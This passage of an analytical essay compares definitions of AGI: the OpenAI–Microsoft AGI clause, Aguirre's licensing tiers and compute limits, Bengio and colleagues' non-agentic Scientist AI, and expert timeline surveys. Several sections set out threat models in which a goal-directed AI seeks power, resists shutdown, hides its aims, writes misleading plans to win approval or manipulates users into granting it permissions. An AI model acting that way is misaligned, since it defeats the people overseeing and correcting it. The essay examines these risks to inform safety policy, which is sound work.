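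OpenAI's view of competition has changed too. The charter treats competition as a danger near the end of a race. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both can be true, but a company that stopped competing to reduce the danger of a race would increase the danger of concentrated power.

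### What AGI would have changed for Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In November 2023, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that once it attained AGI, that system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. OpenAI said Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity".

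The clause was therefore meant as a safeguard against concentrated power, because it would have stopped one of the world's largest companies from acquiring AGI through an investment. On its own, though, it would only have left AGI with OpenAI, and the outcome would have depended on the nonprofit's conduct. The terms OpenAI described also did not require a safety test of the system.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. According to OpenAI, Microsoft would have had no licence to the AGI system but would have kept its licences to earlier technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a broader loss, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void.

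The terms changed several times.

| Terms | Test for AGI | Who could declare it | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board, by OpenAI's 2023 account | Microsoft's rights, at least to the AGI itself |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | The board, by OpenAI's 2023 account | As before |
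| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, with confirmation by an expert panel | Revenue share, some exclusive rights, access to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### The $100 billion test

The profit figure comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, which says that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed the agreement. In November 2023, OpenAI still publicly gave the charter's definition and said its board would decide whether AGI had been achieved. Both accounts could be correct if the board made that decision using the criterion in the agreement.

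The reported test concerns the ability to make a profit rather than actual profit, which seems easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". Somebody would have had to predict what a system could earn, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had good reasons to predict different amounts. Profit also depends on competition and pricing as well as ability. A system that could do every job might earn very little if five companies sold equally good ones, and its developer would earn nothing by giving it away.

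A profit test makes sense as protection for investors, because they would get their money before losing their rights. California Insider describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo with a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. The target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. After four rises it would be about $191 billion before inflation (92 × 1.2⁴). The memo is about Microsoft's return and may have had no connection with the AGI test. But if the test was tied to what investors were owed, the threshold for AGI would have risen each year for purely financial reasons.

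### Who could declare AGI, and what they stood to gain

In November 2023 the decision lay with six board members, three of whom, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for technology start-ups, told VentureBeat that OpenAI was trying to build in a safeguard by having a majority of directors who held no shares in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual to give a board such a specific technical question but saw no legal obstacle. He thought a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft was a minority investor whose interest in profit could conflict with the mission of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

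The directors had a duty to humanity, but OpenAI also had its own interests. Declaring AGI early would have freed its best technology from Microsoft's licence. But it might also have damaged relations with Microsoft, which supplied its computers, and Altman said at the time that OpenAI still needed a lot of computing power to reach AGI. Microsoft wanted the declaration to come as late as possible. It had no vote but did have influence. GeekWire's report on the Musk trial describes testimony that Microsoft, which had at one point provided 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, had effective approval rights over major corporate transactions.

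The arrangement also depended on who sat on the board. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, he returned as chief executive, and five of the six directors lost or gave up their seats. Their successors inherited the power to declare AGI under the same definition.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service. Microsoft would also lose its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

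The panel could only block a declaration by OpenAI. If OpenAI made none, AGI would not exist for the purposes of the contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the lack of any public definition, criteria or list of members. Outsiders did not know who would choose or pay the experts, so they could not judge how independent the panel was.

Microsoft now stood to both gain and lose from a declaration of AGI. The October agreement gave it about 27% of OpenAI, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put its reported share of revenue at roughly 20%. If OpenAI had $50 billion of revenue in some year, Microsoft would receive $10 billion. If a verified declaration ended the payments immediately, OpenAI would keep that money, and Microsoft's stake would entitle it to at most $2.7 billion of it, leaving Microsoft at least $7.3 billion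 worse off. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to want AGI to come late, while OpenAI's other shareholders had a reason to want it early.

Microsoft could now try to build AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. Both companies could measure computation without agreeing on what AGI was.

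In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming that AGI had been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusive rights.

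The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) also concluded that the panel was gone. Brockman, OpenAI's president, later supported this reading. When he suggested in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

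Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, with billions of dollars at stake. By September 2026, OpenAI could talk about AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft. This change removed a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft's reason to resist a declaration, but it also removed what was left of the original plan to withhold AGI from an investor.

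### Job loss, power, and what a wage can't show

An economic definition draws attention first to unemployment, because it compares machines with people at paid work. But the word "most" is a bad guide to when unemployment starts. On the island, clerical workers are at risk as soon as the AI does clerical work better and more cheaply, even if it can do nothing else. Clerical work makes up only 20% of the tasks, 25% of the hours and 16% of the wages.

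The definition also raises the issue of concentrated power, which the charter says OpenAI must avoid. If machines do most paid work, money that went to workers can go to the machines' owners instead, and workers can no longer exert pressure by striking. How far this goes depends on the market. If one company owns the island's only AI system, it can charge almost the full $170,000 a week that desk workers used to earn. If competition drives the price down to a fifth of that, sellers receive $34,000 between them and buyers save $136,000. The AI has the same abilities in both cases, so a test for AGI would give the same result.

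A dangerous ability with little economic value can have almost no weight in such a definition. Suppose a part-time virologist works 10 of the island's 10,000 working hours. A system that outperformed the world's best virologists would add 0.1 percentage points to the AI's share by hours, although it might help someone start a pandemic. Measuring by wages also gives this ability little weight, because wages reflect what customers will pay for a skill, and few customers will pay for new pathogens. In the charter, OpenAI says it expects AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI. Altman's 2026 principles discuss pathogens and cyberattacks as dangers from very capable models, without requiring that those models do most human work.

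Measures based on sales also leave out models that a developer keeps for internal use, which the October 2025 terms counted as confidential research. These models earn nothing directly, but they could still escape the developer's control or help someone who stole a copy.

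## Keep the Future Human: risk where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI but doesn't explain how autonomy relates to the danger. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, bases a policy proposal on that connection. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. He argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could still build systems that lack at least one of these properties, under rules that depend on how many the systems have.

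### Three properties

Aguirre uses "autonomy" to mean a system's independence of action, which ranges from only answering questions to carrying out a plan unsupervised. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, including new ones, and intelligence is its competence at cognitive tasks. A Go program is intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. According to Aguirre, only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and a machine that did so could replace people wholesale.

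*Keep the Future Human* argues that "human-level AI" is a poor description, because people differ enormously and AI is far above them at some tasks and below them at others. It favors grading general-purpose AI instead.

| Grade | What it can do | Aguirre's examples, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | A broad range of tasks at the average human level | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
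| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously | None |
| Superintelligence | Far more than humans in all domains, even when experts work together | None |

Full AGI is a very high standard, since no single person meets it. The essay also defines it slightly inconsistently. Its summary and table require autonomy, but Aguirre's formal definition mentions only skill and learning. A system that outdid every expert but only answered questions would therefore meet the formal definition but not the other two.

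He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which combines general ability up to the human level, specialised programs and guaranteed human control. Several limited systems could work together in ways that people can inspect, much like Drexler's services.

### Tiers, liability and limits on computation

For his proposed licensing system, Aguirre rates an AI system's intelligence, generality and autonomy as weak or strong. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. Generality is strong if the system does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. Autonomy is strong if the system can perform long tasks or complex real-world actions without much oversight, or "can easily be made to".

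| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
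| RT-4 | Above either limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. RT-4 would last until governments agreed internationally to lift the limits.

Tern, the imaginary office system, is strong in generality but weak in intelligence, because it only matches typical workers. It counts as strong in autonomy even though it stops every hour for approval, because its developer could remove that step in an afternoon. Tern therefore belongs in RT-2. If it reached expert level, it would move to RT-3 with or without the approvals, so Aguirre's wording gives a developer no reason to keep them once they have become meaningless.

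Licensing takes years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could order a dangerous project to stop. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable, or trained and run with less than a tenth of the computation allowed.

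Aguirre counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), basic steps of arithmetic. Developers would report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The hard limits would start at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, mainly to prevent superintelligence.

The speed limit allows very different amounts of work depending on the model. By Aguirre's rough estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so 10,000 to 100,000 copies could run within the limit. But o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the full limit, to solve ARC-AGI puzzles at human speed.

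The limit on total computation also restricts autonomy, though only for very large systems. The total for any AI output includes training and all earlier AI work that fed into it, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. An agent working alone at top speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in at most 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Tern's approvals wouldn't reduce the total unless the person changed the plan.

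These limits may not last. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the strongest general models, after five years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what once took about 10²⁹ (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). He accepts that governments might have to lower the limits or regulate abilities directly.

### What fails without autonomy

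Aguirre expects a full AGI to have goals and act on them. Power helps with almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to seek it, and would do so at least as well as people do. It could also design better versions of itself. Humans would then be like a chief executive whose staff all worked a hundred times faster.

If the system only answers questions, the argument that having goals leads to acquiring power does not hold. But people could still ask it to design its successor, so AI could improve too fast for anyone to check. They might also follow its advice on every important decision, which Aguirre also counts as losing control.

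*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to training. A developer may describe a goal badly, or the system may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in tests and the wrong behaviour later. Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off and to hide its aims while it is still weaker than people. This argument doesn't apply to a system without a goal, because survival wouldn't help it achieve anything.

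Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make the same connection by defining AGI as a generally intelligent agent, possibly a robot, that is better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. They assume that this agent pursues goals. They argue that if its goals differ from those its designers intended, and it is able to dominate humanity, it probably would, because domination helps achieve so many goals. This argument requires autonomy, because a system must have goals for them to differ from what its designers intended.

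The argument about misuse in *Keep the Future Human* doesn't require autonomy, because a small group that controlled an obedient AGI could use it to subjugate everyone else.

Autonomy may not be enough for a takeover either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the objection that a moderate amount of power would serve most goals as well as an extreme amount and be easier to get. They reply that taking over would be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that companies have reasons to give AI open-ended goals. An open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". They accept that systems with limited goals might be less dangerous, so two equally autonomous systems could pose very different risks.

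Bengio and colleagues use "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to a human's, whether or not it is an agent. This lets them propose a highly intelligent system that isn't an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wouldn't call that system AGI, however intelligent it was, so a ban on AGI might or might not cover it, depending on whose definition legislators used.

### Withholding goals or withholding permissions

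Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people say and do, whereas current models learn to imitate or please people. If somebody asked whether a drug was safe, the system would estimate the probability that it was, even if that person hoped for a different answer.

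A forecast can also influence events, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. To prevent this, users could ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist.

Scientist AI could also check agents' work by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Whoever sets the limit has to consider how many actions the agent will take. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

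Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training task has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. However, their guarantees apply only as computation grows without limit. Any real system would be an approximation, and the paper is a research plan with no test results to show how good that approximation would be.

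They describe agency as depending on intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Developers can therefore try to build a system without goals, or restrict what a system with goals can do. Tern's approvals only restrict what it can do, so if Tern had goals of its own, it could still write misleading plans to get approval.

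Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend working on restrictions now, because researchers don't yet understand AI systems' inner tendencies well enough. They distinguish affordances, such as a connection to a company's bank account, from permissions, such as authority to pay small bills without asking. Developers should grant only the affordances and permissions that the task requires. This also limits the damage from ordinary malfunctions, which would remain even if someone solved misalignment. But Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into granting it more.

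### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, following the answer, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could do the user's part. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

He suggests training models that are bad at planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. The restriction on oracles looks easy to get round. A program could query an oracle for the probability that a rival company goes bankrupt after action A, B or C, and get 10%, 40% and 25%. It would then carry out B, although the oracle had only made predictions. Because the user would supply the goal, a hidden goal is less likely. But a badly described goal would be as dangerous as before, since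 the program would take whichever action scored highest, even one that would horrify its user.

Bengio and colleagues propose combining technical guardrails with security and law. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for programs that ask thousands of such questions and cut them off, but it can't do this once it publishes the model's weights. Withholding autonomy therefore protects reasonably well against accidents at a careful company, but only weakly against somebody who wants an agent and has a copy of the model.

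### Why buyers want agents, and how autonomous they have become

Even a careful company may not keep the restrictions for long, because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives advice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this demand as a reason to assume AGI will be an agent. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI more permissions in riskier settings, until a single failure could cause a loss of control.

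Suppose approvals for each copy of Tern take five minutes of a manager's time per hour, at a cost of $5. A developer running 1,000 copies for 2,000 hours a year would save $10 million a year by dropping the approvals. Suppose also that dropping them creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion. Strict liability would then add an expected cost of $10 million a year, enough to cancel the saving. But if the developer is worth only $1 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is only $1 million a year and it still gains.

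Threatening executives with personal liability, as Aguirre proposes, would help a little, but he agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing very large disasters. Bengio and colleagues hope that non-agentic systems will provide enough of AI's benefits to make an international agreement on agents easier to reach. That seems plausible for scientific research, where people can run the experiments themselves, but less so where the main benefit is that people no longer have to do the work.

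When Aguirre wrote his essay, most general models couldn't carry out complex plans that required high accuracy. METR's 16-hour estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's autonomous runs on the Linux kernel suggest that this has changed, at least in software. Aguirre had already rated o3 as strong in intelligence. By his criteria, the leading general models of 2026 probably belong in RT-3, and their developers would have needed government approval before training them. Models can be in that tier without being full AGI because its triggers are lower than the threshold in his definition of AGI.

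METR's estimate comes from test conditions, so it doesn't show how long businesses let agents work unchecked. Tests may also be a poor guide to how agents behave in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and would apply outside the experiment. They rated the case for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious gaps. None of the studies got a high rating for applying outside the experiment.

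The systems in these studies were from mid-2025 or earlier, so current agents may well be more capable. Uuk and colleagues also treat autonomy, complex goals and generality as parts of agency, so their rating can't show how much of the evidence concerns autonomy alone, the property Aguirre wants to regulate separately.

### Misuse needs little autonomy

Someone planning a poisoning may need only instructions from an AI system and be able to do the rest themselves. Aguirre recognises that a capable tool could replace the team of chemists a criminal would otherwise have to recruit. Yet a narrow, passive system that knew more about viruses than any living expert would be strong only in intelligence. Under his tiers, it would need no approval before training and could qualify for exemption from strict liability on two grounds. In a footnote, he says that such a system should probably go in a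 higher tier. This exception makes sense, but it makes the safeguard depend on whether a system has a dangerous skill, regardless of how many of the three properties it has.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that less autonomy could make misuse easier. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. A system without goals can't resist in this way, though developers can still train it to refuse. They note that agents weaker than AGI can make misuse worse, because such agents can carry out harmful plans themselves and create more points of attack. Their trade-off between misalignment and misuse is therefore most convincing for systems far more capable than their users.

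Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safety training may be enough to stop tools from helping criminals, if developers control access. He also says people can bypass current methods with modest effort, so most of the protection would have to come from controlling access.

### Whether autonomy belongs in the definition

The best reason to include autonomy in a definition of AGI is that the arguments about AI seizing power depend on autonomy. With such a definition, developers can see which property to leave out, and they have a legal reason to do so if regulation follows the definition. Including autonomy also fits what many people have in mind when they imagine AGI as a rival to humans.

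One reason to leave autonomy out of the definition is that a company can change a system's autonomy overnight, as Tern's developer could, without changing its abilities. Aguirre's wording, "can easily be made to", avoids this problem, but then nearly every capable general model may count as autonomous, and the definition hardly separates tools from agents. Including autonomy also draws attention away from misuse and makes it harder to discuss Bengio and colleagues' proposal, because a very intelligent system that isn't an agent would have no obvious name.

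Google DeepMind's six-step autonomy scale avoids these problems by keeping autonomy separate from the level of AGI. Aguirre's tiers nearly do the same because they rate each property before adding up the ratings. For safeguards, the tiers are more useful than his definition of full AGI, and they would be even more useful if they distinguished a system without goals from one that lacks permission to act. Scientist AI and a version of Tern that needs approval to act might both count as "passive", but only Tern could have a reason to deceive the person checking its work.

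## Expert forecasts under different definitions

How long governments have to set up a licensing system like Aguirre's depends on when the systems it covers will exist. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the people who collect them describe AGI differently. The best evidence is a survey whose organisers randomly assigned AI researchers one of two nearly equivalent questions and got dates 69 years apart.

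### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has run this survey four times since 2016. In October 2023 its staff wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal the year before. They offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on its dangers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 researchers (15%) took part. Most questions went to a random 5–50% of them so that the survey could include more questions.

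*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares survey answers on two milestones. High-level machine intelligence exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour requires every occupation to be fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both milestones, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

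Grace and colleagues received 1,714 answers to the task question and 774 to the occupation question. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

Forecasts that put full automation of labour later than high-level machine intelligence are hard to defend. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating on them and talking to their families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and every other job too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it might come earlier, because many tasks are not part of any job.

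On the same curves, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports a 20% chance that machines will be able to do the work of every occupation by 2051, but a more than 50% chance that they will beat people at every task by then. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to believe there was at least a 30% chance that machines would beat people at every task but be unable to do some job. Probably no respondent believed this, since different people answered the two questions. But random groups this large should have similar opinions on average, so the gap must come mainly from the questions.

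Because the two milestones are so similar, the 69-year gap between their forecasts shows how much wording alone can change a forecast.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give a later date. People may also picture a "task" as something short and well defined, and a job as all the judgement needed to connect such tasks. "Every task" literally includes that judgement, but respondents may not have read it that way.

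The curve-fitting did not create the gap, because it already appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski lists.

| What respondents estimated (2023) | Median answer, every task | Median answer, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Another survey result supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If each area kept progressing at the same average rate, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24-year forecast for every task and far from the 93-year forecast for every occupation. This is rough evidence, since it assumes a constant rate of progress and leaves out areas nobody works in yet.

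Adamczewski combines the task and occupation questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the gap between the dates comes only from the wording. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions, but there is a good reason to try, because other writers have reported the task date far more widely and most readers have seen only that earlier date.

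### The gap since 2016

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
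| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the task date moved 19 years closer. The gap between the task and occupation dates was always at least 56 years, so the wording of the question affected the forecast more than eight years of AI news did. A journalist who compared the 2016 task date with the 2024 occupation date would report that experts now expect human-level AI 37 years later than they used to, although both dates had moved closer.

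The 2024 survey has weaknesses of its own. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts took its names from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published and predate most of the progress in AI agents.

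### Tests, panels and polls

The forecasting website Metaculus replaces phrases such as "every task" with lists of tests. For its question on "weakly general AI", a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges can't tell it from a person
- score 90% on sentences whose pronouns are hard to interpret
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
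- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The tests for Metaculus's "first general AI system" are harder:

- a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to catch the system out and can send it images and sound
- an average of 90% on exam questions from 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%
- 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt
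- the assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed medians of August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the general one.

These are close to operational definitions, but their precise criteria introduce technicalities. The weak version allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A model trained on much of the Internet has probably seen more, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Somebody also has to run all four tests on one system and publish the results, so forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will do this. A system might also pass every test on either list but be unable to do a week of office work.

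The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. It defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

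These dates assume that AGI will be developed, so they are not directly comparable with forecasts that don't make that assumption. For example, an expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and think that, if it does, it is equally likely to come before or after 2050. That expert gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median date without the assumption would be later than 2050.

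The news outlet Cybernews used a looser definition when it polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research in October 2026. It asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was three to five years. The sample is too small for much confidence in the exact percentages.

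| Who answered | Date asked | What must exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Four harder tests, including assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
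| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
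| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The medians range from 2028 to 2116. Looser definitions usually get earlier dates, as expected. One exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Its definition leaves out physical work, which should make the forecast earlier, and it was conducted in 2026, after another year of rapid progress. Its experts still gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2024 for a definition that covers every task. The two surveys also differ in whom they asked, in their conditions and in who decides that the event has happened, so the definition can't be the only cause of the gap.

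### A plan that takes ten years

Suppose a government starts building an inspection system for advanced AI in January 2027 and needs ten years to train inspectors, agree technical standards and negotiate with other countries. When inspections began in January 2037, both of Metaculus's dates would have passed several years earlier. The date forecast in 2024 for every task would still be five years away, and the date for every occupation 61 years away.

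The median is also a poor deadline, because a government that aims for it accepts a 50% chance of being late. If this government would accept only a 10% chance, the 2023 survey gives it a deadline of 2027 for machines that can do every task and 2037 for machines that can do every occupation. By the same survey, a plan that finishes in 2037 would therefore be just in time under one definition and ten years late under the other.

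One way to choose a date is to decide which systems the government wants to inspect. Tern, the imaginary office system, only matches typical workers, so it falls short of every AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute definition in the table. It could still write software for an extortion scheme. If the government wants to inspect systems like Tern, the dates for those definitions are all too late. The date when AI can do every occupation is also too late for planning income support, since clerks may lose their jobs long before surgeons do. The survey dates are also for when AI could do the work, not when it will be widely used. That suits planning against misuse, since an attacker needs only one working system, but job losses depend on adoption, which may take years longer.

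The government can also make its plan depend less on the date. Rules on who may use a dangerous model might take months, while an international inspectorate takes a decade. If officials put the quicker measures in place first, some protection would exist even before the earliest date in the table.

### Disagreement that a shared definition would not remove

People who answer the same question still disagree widely about when a milestone will arrive. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task, 15% of respondents said 7 years or fewer and 15% said 50 or more. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected this milestone significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America.

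Adamczewski found that respondents were polarised on whether labour would be fully automated by 2100. Based on the curve fitted to each person's answers, one large cluster put the probability near 100% and another put it near zero. Some of this split may reflect a hidden disagreement about what "full automation" means, if the sceptics were thinking of a job they could not imagine a machine doing. But many of them probably just expected slower progress.

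The Forecasting Research Institute's question about software leaves much less room for misreading. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at METR's software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Different definitions of AGI can't explain the nine-year gap between the earliest and latest medians, because the question doesn't mention AGI.

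When the survey opened in April 2026, AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030. The experts therefore seem to have expected progress to slow down, and a better definition would not resolve whether it will.

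Forecasts for the same milestone also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half its respondents when the chance would reach fixed levels, such as 50%, and asked the other half what the chance was within fixed periods, such as 20 years. For every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. This may be because people who see a date 10 or 20 years ahead are reluctant to give a high probability to something so dramatic.

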